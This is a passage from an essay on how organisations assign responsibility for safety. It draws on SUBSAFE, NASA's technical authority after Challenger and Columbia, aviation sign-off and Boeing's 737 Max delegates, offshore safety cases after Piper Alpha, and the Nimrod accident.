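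Diversity training and appraisals that scored managers on diversity were the least effective policies. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains came where employers made someone responsible, by setting up a committee, appointing full-time staff or writing a plan with goals. Training and appraisal also worked better at workplaces that had done this.

Training is meant to make every manager behave a little differently, but it makes nobody responsible for checking whether they do. A staff member responsible for promotion figures can ask why one department has promoted nobody, and ask again the next year. The same probably applies to routine parts of safety, such as whether staff have completed inspections or fixed known faults.

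The diversity study's findings apply less well to preventing disasters. A company can count its managers every year, but an AI developer or oil company may go decades without a major accident, so the person responsible gets no comparable feedback. Improving diversity also seldom requires anyone to stop production. The study covered committees as well as individual staff, so it supports assigning responsibility for the work rather than naming one person.

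Dobbin's two studies are compatible. Diversity staff pursued the goal they were appointed for, and outsiders could check the result. Many risk officers, by contrast, had learned to see their job as getting the most profit from the risk regulators allowed.

### Separating technical decisions from the schedule

The US Navy has gone further than banks by taking some decisions away from managers responsible for cost and schedule. In April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank on a test dive with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. That December the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme covering the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface if it floods.

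Under SUBSAFE, a programme manager runs the work and controls the budget, while a separate technical authority sets the standards. The manager can choose only among designs that the authority accepts and cannot waive a requirement to save time. A safety and quality office, independent of both, checks compliance. The Navy will not certify a submarine without documented measurements and tests of the critical parts. It would not accept an assurance like the one TSB received from its supplier, which said it felt "comfortable" about unfinished tests.

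Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* had not been certified under SUBSAFE. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines since 1963.

But the earlier rate includes some very primitive submarines. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of *Thresher*, the Navy lost only two others, USS *Cochino* after a battery fire and USS *Stickleback* after a collision. SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent either kind of accident. That leaves *Thresher* as the only relevant loss in the roughly 18 years between the war and the start of the programme. At that rate, the Navy could have expected to lose three or four more submarines by now, although a rate based on a single sinking is little better than a guess.

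The record of no such losses among certified submarines is still impressive, but training, navigation and hull design improved over the same period, and the fleet shrank after the Cold War. Britain, with a much smaller fleet and its own safety rules, has never lost a nuclear submarine either. SUBSAFE probably helped, since it addresses the weaknesses that investigators found after *Thresher*, but it is hard to say how much of the record is due to the separate technical authority rather than to better piping.

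The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* studied SUBSAFE as a possible model for NASA. Foam struck the shuttle's wing at launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. While it was in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue them. As with *Challenger* in 1986, the people deciding whether a technical problem was acceptable also had to keep to a schedule.

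The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and alone could grant waivers to them. It would decide what counted as an abnormal event, which mattered because managers had come to treat lost foam as routine. It would also independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

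NASA adopted a version of this, and a disagreement in June 2006 showed the limits of that power. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to support launching *Discovery* because foam could still come off part of its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely.

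The objection reached Griffin, who had to overrule it openly, and that was a clear improvement on *Columbia*. But Scolese and O'Connor could not stop the launch. The safe return does not show who was right, because even a flight with a serious risk of disaster will usually succeed.

The oil company BP did the reverse of what the *Columbia* board recommended. Amoco had a central unit for preventing fires and explosions that reported to top management, and BP closed it after taking over the company. In March 2005 an explosion at a former Amoco refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. SINTEF suggests that losing the unit may have left BP's executives unaware of the danger. However, BP had also repeatedly cut the refinery's costs, and the control-room operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

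Each of these organisations changed or neglected several things at once, so we can't tell from them what a technical authority achieves alone. Writers also choose famous cases because they ended unusually well or badly. Organisations that had an independent authority and an ordinary accident, or had no such authority and were fine, attract much less attention.

### Power that people will use

Claymore's manual included the power to stop production, but it did not settle who should act when Claymore lost contact with Piper. Davidson saw the danger early and, by Sandlin's account, could have shut down production himself, but he may not have known this or may not have thought it was his place. Everyone who might need to stop work, or might see someone else hesitating, should know who can stop it and when. A company can test this cheaply with an exercise in which the usual decision-maker is unreachable.

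The person must also be able to stop the work without permission from anyone who gains from continuing it. A risk officer who must first persuade the chief executive can only advise. The usual objection is that one nervous person could paralyse the organisation. One answer is to let a named person stop the work immediately, but require someone more senior to approve the restart and give written reasons. Unnecessary stops would then last hours rather than months. The same arrangement could apply to whoever can halt the training of an AI model.

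Stopping work costs money, and a company that counts lost production against a platform manager's targets penalizes the manager for being careful. Money from outside the project can cover both the delay and the staff who check the work. This is partly why the *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board wanted headquarters to fund NASA's technical authority.

The hardest part of giving people the power to stop is handling a stop that turns out to have been unnecessary. Most stops will be unnecessary if people stop when they are unsure, and colleagues will watch what happens to whoever made the decision. Organisational researchers often retell the story of a seaman on the aircraft carrier USS *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool. The next day, the seaman's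 superiors commended him at a ceremony on deck, even though he had lost the tool.

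## Sign-off in aviation and spaceflight

An aircraft engineer can keep an airliner on the ground by refusing to sign a form. Aviation rules require signatures at several levels, from the executive who controls the budget to the person who checks the bolts. How much protection these signatures give depends on what each signer vouches for and what happens when someone refuses to sign.

### Who signs for what

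European rules require each airline and maintenance company to appoint an accountable manager, who must have the authority to ensure that the company can pay for its work and do it to the required standard. At a maintenance company, this manager signs a commitment in the company's manual to follow the rules. If the manager is not the chief executive, the chief executive must sign too.

A 2015 rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airlines to name an accountable executive. That person must have final authority over the airline's operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety. The FAA extended the rule to aircraft manufacturers in 2024.

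Under these rules, an airline cannot give the title to a safety chief who has no budget. If the airline puts off repairs to save money, inspectors can question the person who decided how much to spend. But the head of a large airline cannot check its aircraft personally, and relies on signatures from much more junior people.

After maintenance, a licensed engineer signs the aircraft back into service. In Europe, the engineer certifies that the company has properly done the work ordered, and must not sign if they know of a fault that endangers the flight. In the United States, the signer also certifies that no known condition makes the aircraft unfit to fly. The licence belongs to the engineer rather than the employer, so an engineer who gives in to pressure to sign risks having the regulator revoke it.

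Even so, in a survey that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published in 2001, more than 30% of licensed engineers admitted signing for a task before it was complete. Some presumably finished the job afterwards, and the survey does not show how often an early signature led to a fault. It is also hard to measure how many errors signatures prevent, because nearly every airliner repair is signed and researchers have few unsigned ones for comparison.

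Flying became much safer as jet engines replaced piston engines, pilots trained in simulators, cockpits gained warnings of nearby ground and other aircraft, and investigators published the causes of crashes, so no single rule can be credited with aviation's safety record. The requirement for an accountable executive came late. American airlines had until March 2018 to comply with the 2015 rule, and by then the airlines it covers had gone nine years without a passenger dying in an accident. Some had adopted its requirements voluntarily before the deadline, but the rule cannot explain most of the improvement.

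### When a second person checks

In June 1990 a cockpit windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet over Oxfordshire, and the escaping air pulled the captain halfway through the gap. He survived. A maintenance manager had fitted the windscreen and signed for his own work. Of the 90 bolts, 84 were too narrow. The rules required a second inspection for some critical parts, but not for windscreens.

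A second inspector would have had a good chance of noticing those bolts. The general case for second inspections is arithmetical. Suppose one careful inspector misses 10% of faults. If a second inspector is equally careful and works independently, only 1% of faults should get past both. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and each now misses 30%, then 9% of faults get through. The company is paying for two inspectors and getting little more than it got from one. (The numbers are invented.)

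Experiments suggest that this danger is real. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight task like the one in Skitka's earlier experiments. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the computer aid had failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine in an Australian children's hospital that required two nurses to check many of the drugs. The required double checks made no clear difference to the number of errors. The nurses almost always did them, but very rarely independently. Usually the first nurse told the second what to expect, which makes it easy for the second to see the expected answer. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a drug without having to,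 perhaps because they asked for help when unsure.

Two people can also share the same misunderstanding. In August 1993 an Excalibur Airways Airbus took off from Gatwick with four of the roll-control panels on its right wing disabled. British investigators found that engineers had independently checked the flight controls without noticing that the panels failed to move. The pilots also missed the problem during their own check, but they landed safely.

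The studies mostly tested inspections that were not really independent, so none of this is a reason to abolish second inspections. American airline rules try to keep inspections independent by forbidding anyone to do a required inspection of their own work. The rules also allow only a supervisor in the inspection unit, or an executive in charge of both inspection and maintenance, to overrule an inspector. This means a maintenance manager who needs the aircraft back by morning cannot overrule the inspector.

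### The signature before Challenger

NASA had no comparable protection for a contractor's signature in January 1986. Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets, which used rubber rings to seal the joints between their sections. On the evening before the launch of *Challenger*, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers in Utah warned NASA on a conference call that cold rubber might not seal in time. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

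NASA's booster managers objected strongly. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, had supported his engineers. A more senior executive, Jerald Mason, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and four managers agreed to recommend a launch. The engineers who had opposed it took no part in the decision.

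NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project and was at the launch site in Florida, was the natural person to sign it, but he refused. His superior Joseph Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed it instead and faxed it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

McDonald had the standing to refuse to sign and did refuse, but this changed only the name on the fax. Kilminster had the formal authority to sign, so the document looked just as valid with his signature. The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know that the engineers still opposed launching.

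In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Over several years, NASA and Thiokol had come to treat damage to the seals as normal, and the engineers' evidence about temperature was incomplete. If she is right, Kilminster may have signed in good faith. That would strengthen the case for passing McDonald's refusal up to the people making the final decision, because they might have questioned risks that the booster managers had grown used to.

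Companies sometimes have to replace a signatory, since people fall ill and are sometimes wrong. But the substitute should know at least as much about the technical question and have no greater stake in going ahead. If the first person refused to sign, their refusal and reasons should go with the document to whoever makes the final decision. When NASA's administrator overruled his chief engineer in 2006, under the technical authority system set up after the *Columbia* accident, he at least knew who had objected and why.

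Thiokol moved McDonald to a lesser job after he told the commission what had happened. The company put him in charge of redesigning the joint after members of Congress objected, but few people who refuse to sign can expect Congress to intervene.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every new aircraft. Since the 1920s, Congress has allowed the government to delegate some of this work, and rules from 2005 let the FAA delegate it to whole companies. Boeing received this authority in 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* reports that more than 1,000 Boeing employees now approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, delegates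 routinely do more than 90% of the certification work on large aircraft.

While doing this work, a delegate is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But Boeing pays the delegate's salary, and the delegate may return to ordinary engineering duties the same day.

In November 2016, while Boeing was certifying the 737 Max, it surveyed its delegates about this arrangement, and more than 520 took part. The results came from a whistleblower and appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Of the respondents, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had encountered it more than once. They blamed heavy workloads, schedules, and the confusion of being both a delegate and one of Boeing's own experts.

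The survey measured delegates' perceptions, and some may have counted an ordinary technical argument as pressure. It also does not show how many gave in. At a 2019 hearing, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, replied that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report pressure. That figure does not show whether they thought reporting it was safe. Muilenburg also said that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. John Hamilton, the chief engineer, added that Boeing trained managers in how to treat delegates and that the FAA had audited the company's response.

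By the time of that hearing, two 737 Max aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Business Jet Traveler notes that the House committee documented several cases in which Boeing's delegates did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In one case, a delegate had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but Boeing did not change the design enough.

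Approval from people other than delegates could also mean less than it appeared to. The committee found that Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. He told the committee he had not known it relied on one sensor. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) also reports the finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest.

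Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee thought this made matters worse, since it meant a compliant aircraft model could still crash twice in five months. When the report appeared, the FAA said its processes had consistently produced safe designs but that it welcomed the scrutiny, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Boeing said change was hard and that it was committed to doing the work.

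### The pilot who went on trial

Prosecutors charged only one person over the crashes, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot. He had not designed or approved MCAS. His job included dealing with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need for the Max. Boeing wanted to avoid mandatory simulator training, which would have cost airlines money.

In November 2016 Forkner messaged a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors charged him with fraud in October 2021. They alleged that he had learned Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds, and that he hid this from the FAA so that the agency would not require more training.

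Forkner's lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that the message described a faulty simulator. Boeing had given some support to this account in written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives, where it mentioned a simulator fault report that closely matched the conditions in the message. In March 2022 a Texas jury deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him on all four remaining charges.

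Boeing had already settled its own criminal case in January 2021, agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and the government accepted that senior management had not facilitated the deception. The official account therefore blamed two mid-level employees. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

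The acquittal does not prove that anyone more senior committed a crime. A dangerous design can result from many poor decisions, none of them criminal. Forkner also had a duty to give the FAA accurate information, so he was not as powerless as the people Elish described in her work on moral crumple zones. But he had little control over the design, and prosecutors could use his messages against him.

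Muilenburg lost his job in December 2019 and left with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million. In 2022 he agreed to pay the SEC $1 million to settle claims that he had misled investors after the crashes. He neither admitted nor denied the claims.

### Protecting the people who sign

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act makes it unlawful for supervisors at companies that build large airliners to interfere with a delegate's work, and lets the FAA fine them personally. It also requires the FAA to provide advisers for delegates. Tom Galantowicz, who ran Boeing's delegate programme, told Aviation Week that every delegate now had at least one named contact at the agency. In September 2022 the FAA issued a policy on preventing interference, according to its page *Certification Reform Efforts*.

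Delegates can take concerns to a direct contact at the FAA if their own managers won't listen. The FAA's allegations about Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina show why they might need to. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA alleged that between 2017 and 2019, delegates there answered to managers the agency had not approved for that role, and that Boeing put some delegates under undue pressure. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.2 million to settle the matter.

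The same year, Boeing created the post of chief aerospace safety officer. The officer reports to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. The unit that manages the delegates is part of the safety officer's organisation. Boeing also separated that unit from the engineers whose designs it examines, so the delegates' managers were less likely to be held responsible when an aircraft was late.

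In a 2022 survey of delegates, 13.9% of respondents reported interference, compared with 40.1% in Boeing's 2019 survey, and the share with concerns about retaliation fell from 37.1% to 24.1%. Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself, while an outside firm ran the 2022 survey and asked different questions. Even so, the fall in reported interference is large enough that conditions probably improved.

The 2020 Act also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel included specialists from NASA and the FAA as well as representatives of airline pilots and Boeing's unions. It examined more than 4,000 pages of documents, conducted over 250 interviews, and published its findings in February 2024.

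The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference but not removed them. A delegate's ordinary supervisor could still affect the delegate's pay and furlough ranking, and took part in the annual audit of their work as a delegate. Some engineers had new supervisors "on paper" but had little contact with them and still reported to their old ones. Boeing could not give the panel any measurements of whether its reforms were working.

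Protecting delegates from pressure by Boeing was also not enough by itself, because FAA managers could still side with the company. FAA employees described cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the delegates and the FAA team supervising them, without consulting either.

The panel found similar weaknesses in the system for reporting safety concerns. Some managers could end up investigating complaints within their own chain of command. Employees doubted that Boeing's "Speak Up" reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently record the reports. Product safety made up about 4% of executives' annual bonus award for 2022. The panel relied mainly on interviews, so it could describe these problems but had less basis for estimating how common they were.

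Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says* quotes a Boeing statement that the company had taken important steps but had more work to do. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

Two months after the panel reported, the engineers' union SPEEA (2024) said two delegates had received damaging performance reviews after resisting pressure from Boeing. Boeing said its own investigation had found no evidence of retaliation. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because Boeing refused to give the union the report it had sent to the FAA. A poor review is an effective way to punish a delegate, since a manager can nearly always give another reason for it.

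### Bolts that nobody signed for

In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, asked for production of the 737 Max to stop. He wrote to Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme, that employees were exhausted and bypassing established processes to keep to the schedule. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first, but took more than five weeks to meet him. When Pierson said the military would stop in such circumstances, Campbell answered, by Pierson's account, that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing continued to increase production, and Pierson retired early.

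The House committee did not find that problems at the factory had caused either crash. But in September 2023, workers at Renton opened a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, to repair rivets on a new 737 Max. They did not create the required record, and the next day someone closed the plug without replacing the four bolts that held it in place. On 5 January 2024, the plug blew off an Alaska Airlines flight at 14,830 feet, about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries.

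The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, explains the failure in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Boeing allowed only certain technicians to open or close door plugs, and none of them was working when the plug was closed. Quality inspectors relied on paperwork to know that a plug had been opened, and no one had recorded this opening, so no inspector checked that the plug was closed properly.

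Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators never found out who had closed the plug, and that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident. The NTSB mainly blamed Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, rather than the unknown worker. It found that the FAA had not ensured that Boeing fixed repeated problems with its records of removed parts. It also found Boeing's safety management system inadequate in the two years before the accident. When the accident happened, Boeing had employed a chief aerospace safety officer for about three years.

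If the worker had signed, investigators would have had someone to question and might have learned more about the pressures on the shift. But they might also have been tempted to stop there. Without a name, they had to explain why the factory had allowed anyone to close the plug without a record. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reports that the NTSB thought both Boeing and the FAA had since improved but still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks.

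Pressure on delegates also continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 Max to keep to the company's delivery schedule, even though the delegate had determined that it did not meet the standards. If the allegation is correct, the employee did this after the 2020 Act, the new safety officer and the more favourable survey.

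Later that month, the FAA let Boeing's delegates resume issuing final safety certificates for some new 737 Max and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with its own inspectors. The FAA had taken over this work for the Max in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Because both groups now certify aircraft from the same production lines, the FAA can compare their findings, which is better evidence of the delegates' independence than a survey.

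Boeing still has its delegated powers in 2026. The FAA renewed them in 2025 for three years instead of the usual five, as it did in 2022, and must decide again in 2028.

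## Safety cases and the people who answer for them

An engineer who signs for an aircraft repair vouches only for that job, but in some industries a person has to vouch for the safety of a whole system, including against accidents it has never had. They do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear industry used safety cases first, and British petrochemical plants, railways and armed forces later adopted them, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a protocol for research on an AI tool in ambulance services.

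Whoever writes a safety case has to work out what could go wrong with a particular system and show that someone has dealt with it. An inspector who certifies compliance instead checks that a company has followed the relevant technical standards, and assumes that a system that meets them is safe.

### A small safety case

Suppose a hospital buys software that warns doctors when they prescribe ten times the intended dose of a drug, perhaps by misplacing a decimal point. A very short safety case for it might look like this. (The numbers are invented.)

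| Part | In this example | What a signer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On adult wards, the software makes tenfold overdoses acceptably rare | Whether the hospital will use it only on adult wards |
| Argument | A doctor who makes the mistake will see a warning and correct it before a nurse gives the drug | Whether doctors can prescribe by another route, such as on paper when the system is down |
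| Evidence | Testers entered 500 tenfold overdoses and the software flagged them all | A sample of the test records, and who ran the tests |
| Assumption | Doctors read the warnings | How often doctors dismiss them |

The software passed all 500 tests, but it could still fail occasionally. When no test fails, a statistical rule of thumb puts the true failure rate below 3 divided by the number of tests, with about 95% confidence. Here that is 0.6%, so if the hospital's doctors make 200 tenfold errors a year, the software should miss about one of them at most.

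But suppose doctors dismiss one in five warnings without reading them, because the software also produces many trivial ones. Then about 40 of the 200 errors get past the doctor even if the software flags every error. Another 5,000 tests would not reveal this, because the weak point is the assumption that doctors read the warnings.

The claim covers only adult wards, and this matters too. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* recounts what happened to Felicity, a four-year-old who received ten times the intended dose of an anticoagulant on five occasions over one weekend. A scan later showed a new bleed in her brain. Her hospital had adapted for children a prescribing system that it used for adults, and staff did not clearly understand what hazards this created. (HSSIB is the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England.)

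Whoever signs a safety case vouches for both the list of hazards and the treatment of each one. The list is the hardest part to check, because nothing in the document reveals a hazard that nobody thought of. A senior signer cannot repeat the tests or read the code, but they can ask which hazards are still open, follow a few of them from first description to final evidence, and ask the people who will use the system what worries them. They can also compare the estimates with the organisation's own records, which takes little expertise and is surprisingly effective.

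### The regime after Piper Alpha

A government inspector visited Piper Alpha in June 1988, a month before the fire. Lord Cullen thought the inspection was superficial. In his 1990 report, he recommended requiring the companies running platforms to find the hazards themselves and show a regulator how they controlled them. He also wanted a different regulator. The Department of Energy both promoted oil production and policed its safety, so the government moved the safety work to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

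The regulations took effect in 1993 and gave existing platforms until late 1995 to obtain an accepted safety case. They place the main duties on a "duty holder", normally the company that operates a production platform or owns a mobile drilling rig. Each platform still has a named manager on board, like the two who kept their platforms producing while Piper burned, but the company answers for the safety case.

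The duty holder must identify everything that could cause a major accident and reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Roughly, this means adding protection until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The duty holder must also have an independent verifier examine the equipment that the safety case relies on, such as fire pumps and shutdown valves. Operating without an accepted safety case is a crime. After acceptance, the duty holder must follow the procedures described in the case and review it at least every five years.

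When HSE staff accept a safety case, they agree that the company's arrangements should control the risks if it carries them out as described. They do not certify that the platform is safe. The company remains responsible, but a well-informed outsider has to read the document before anyone relies on it.

### What the leak figures can show

The Piper fire began with a gas leak, so regulators treat leaks of oil and gas as an early warning of disaster. Companies reported 241 leaks in the year to March 2002, down from 270 the year before, according to an HSE notice in WiredGov's *OFFSHORE HYDROCARBON RELEASES DOWN IN 2001/2* (2003). In 2025 they reported 67, according to *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) from OEUK, the industry's trade body.

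The more dangerous leaks have also become rarer. Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks* reports 61 major or significant leaks in 2008/09, then the lowest figure since HSE took over, and 85 and 73 in the next two years. In 2025 there were 19 significant leaks and no major ones. OEUK's *Quarterly HCR 2026 Q1* (2026) shows one major leak in the first three months of 2026.

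Short-term changes in these totals can mislead. The total fell by 27%, from 92 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, but much of the drop was in minor leaks that companies report only under rules derived from a European directive. Without those leaks, the total fell from 62 to 56. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives a total of 52 for 2022 under the main British reporting rules, so 2025 looks slightly worse than 2022 on that measure.

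Classification also involves judgement. Notes from a meeting between HSE, industry and unions (HSE, 2025) record that some significant gas releases in 2024 were put in a lower category because of where they happened or how likely they were to escalate. A union representative at the meeting reported maintenance backlogs and a fear of raising concerns. Workers who are afraid to speak up may also report fewer small leaks, which would make the figures look better.

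The long-term fall is too large for changes in reporting to explain easily, and no fire or explosion on a British platform since Piper Alpha has killed nearly as many people. But it is hard to say how much the safety-case regime contributed.

HSE's figures begin in October 1992, only months before the new rules, so nobody can compare leaks before and after. The rules also reached the whole industry at about the same time, so there is no group of British platforms without them to use as a comparison. British oil and gas production has fallen by roughly three-quarters since 2000, about as much as the number of leaks has. Output is an imperfect measure of the opportunity for leaks, since an old platform has much the same pipes and valves whether it produces a lot of oil or a little. Even so, some of the improvement must come from having less oil and gas to leak.

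HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* describes other influences on leaks. Ageing equipment and cost cutting would tend to cause them, while the regulator had its own targets for reducing them.

Naming a duty holder is an especially unlikely explanation, because everyone knew before 1988 that Occidental ran Piper Alpha. The new obligations required companies to write down how a disaster could happen, convince a regulator with no stake in production, and pay someone independent to check the equipment.

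### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had met a very hot surface in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and that the crew could not reach.

The Nimrod had a safety case. The Ministry of Defence had introduced such documents for military aircraft only a few years earlier, and the Nimrod had been in service since 1969. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two stages of the work, identifying and assessing the hazards. The ministry's Nimrod team had to deal with whatever remained. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

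Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, reviewed the accident for the defence secretary and reported in October 2009. He found that when BAE presented its work at a meeting in 2004, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% had no classification. BAE's staff deliberately did not tell the ministry how much they had left unfinished. The ministry's team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ, which had not read the reports, sent someone to the meeting without a proper briefing and supported the sign-off.

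The ministry's team then closed the remaining hazards on what Haddon-Cave considered an inadequate basis. One concerned the area where the fire probably started, which had fuel pipes close to a hot-air duct. The safety case rated a fuel leak there "improbable", meaning it might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. The RAF's board of inquiry later counted about 40 fuel leaks a year across the Nimrod fleet. Not all were in that area, but the maintenance records should have made any reader doubt the rating.

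Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* says he thought the underlying problem was a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this will treat the safety case as paperwork, and may see an open hazard as a gap in the document rather than a danger to the crew.

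He named ten people. The Independent reports that three came from BAE, two from QinetiQ and five from the ministry, including two of the most senior officers in the armed forces. BAE replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

Some critics thought he had named the wrong people. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a website hostile to the review, objects that he criticised General Sir Sam Cowan for savings of 20% over four years, yet praised an earlier RAF chief engineer who served during three successive cuts of 28% to the airworthiness budget. Despite the site's hostility, the objection is fair, because when a hazard has existed for decades, whom an investigator blames depends partly on how far back he or she looks.

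Responsibility was clear, because the leader of the ministry's Nimrod team held a formal letter giving him authority over the aircraft's airworthiness. He passed the safety case to a fairly junior colleague and, according to Haddon-Cave, did not supervise the work adequately. He also had to manage the fleet's budget and keep aircraft available while the ministry was cutting costs and reorganising, so safety competed for his time with more visible problems.

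The three organisations also relied on one another. BAE could expect its customer to check the work, the customer could rely on BAE's knowledge as the manufacturer and on an independent adviser, and the adviser could assume somebody else had gone through the details. The assurances given to TSB's directors had built up in much the same way.

### Military duty holders

In April 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator within defence. It made particular commanders "duty holders". Unlike offshore duty holders, they are individuals, personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying they control.

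The first of three levels of responsibility is usually the commander of a base or an aircraft force. The second is a senior officer who oversees several forces, and the third is the head of the service. A commander who cannot reduce a risk to a tolerable level must pass it up or stop the flying. Engineers in the ministry's equipment organisation remain responsible for whether the aircraft's design is sound, so the person who needs the aircraft does not also decide whether it is fit to fly.

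Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be shorter and written by people who knew the system. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains that he proposed renaming them "risk cases", which would remind authors that they were looking for danger.

The military does now stop flying when it has doubts about safety. In April 2014 the RAF grounded all its air cadet gliders over concerns about their airworthiness. No crash had forced the decision, and it was unpopular because many teenagers lost their chance to fly for years. This is some evidence that commanders had begun to insist on proof of safety, whereas the Nimrod team had assumed their aircraft was safe.

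A duty holder may not control the money needed to reduce a risk. In July 2012 two RAF Tornado jets collided over the Moray Firth, killing three of the four crew. The official inquiry listed the lack of a collision-warning system among the contributory factors. The Ministry of Defence had been considering one since the 1990s but repeatedly delayed it. A duty holder in this position can restrict flying or report the risk to superiors, but can't install equipment that the ministry has not bought.

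The ministry extended duty holding to other dangerous activities, and the Army's Ajax armoured vehicle raises doubts about how well it works there. David King, who reviewed the programme for the ministry in 2021, found that trials had exposed soldiers to harmful noise and vibration despite earlier warnings. He concluded that the system for buying equipment did not give safety the same weight as cost, schedule and military capability. In November 2025 a minister declared the first Ajax vehicles ready for service. Later that month the Army stopped using them after about 30 soldiers fell ill on an exercise. The minister said senior defence staff had assured him in writing that the vehicle was safe.

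These cases do not show whether military flying is safer because of duty holders. The RAF retired the Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2010, replaced other old types, and ended combat operations in Afghanistan in 2014. Any of these changes would reduce accidents. The Defence Safety Authority, which absorbed the aviation regulator in 2015, has repeatedly warned about shortages of qualified and experienced staff. Without enough engineers, a duty holder may be formally responsible for a risk that nobody has had time to examine.

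### Safety cases for hospital software

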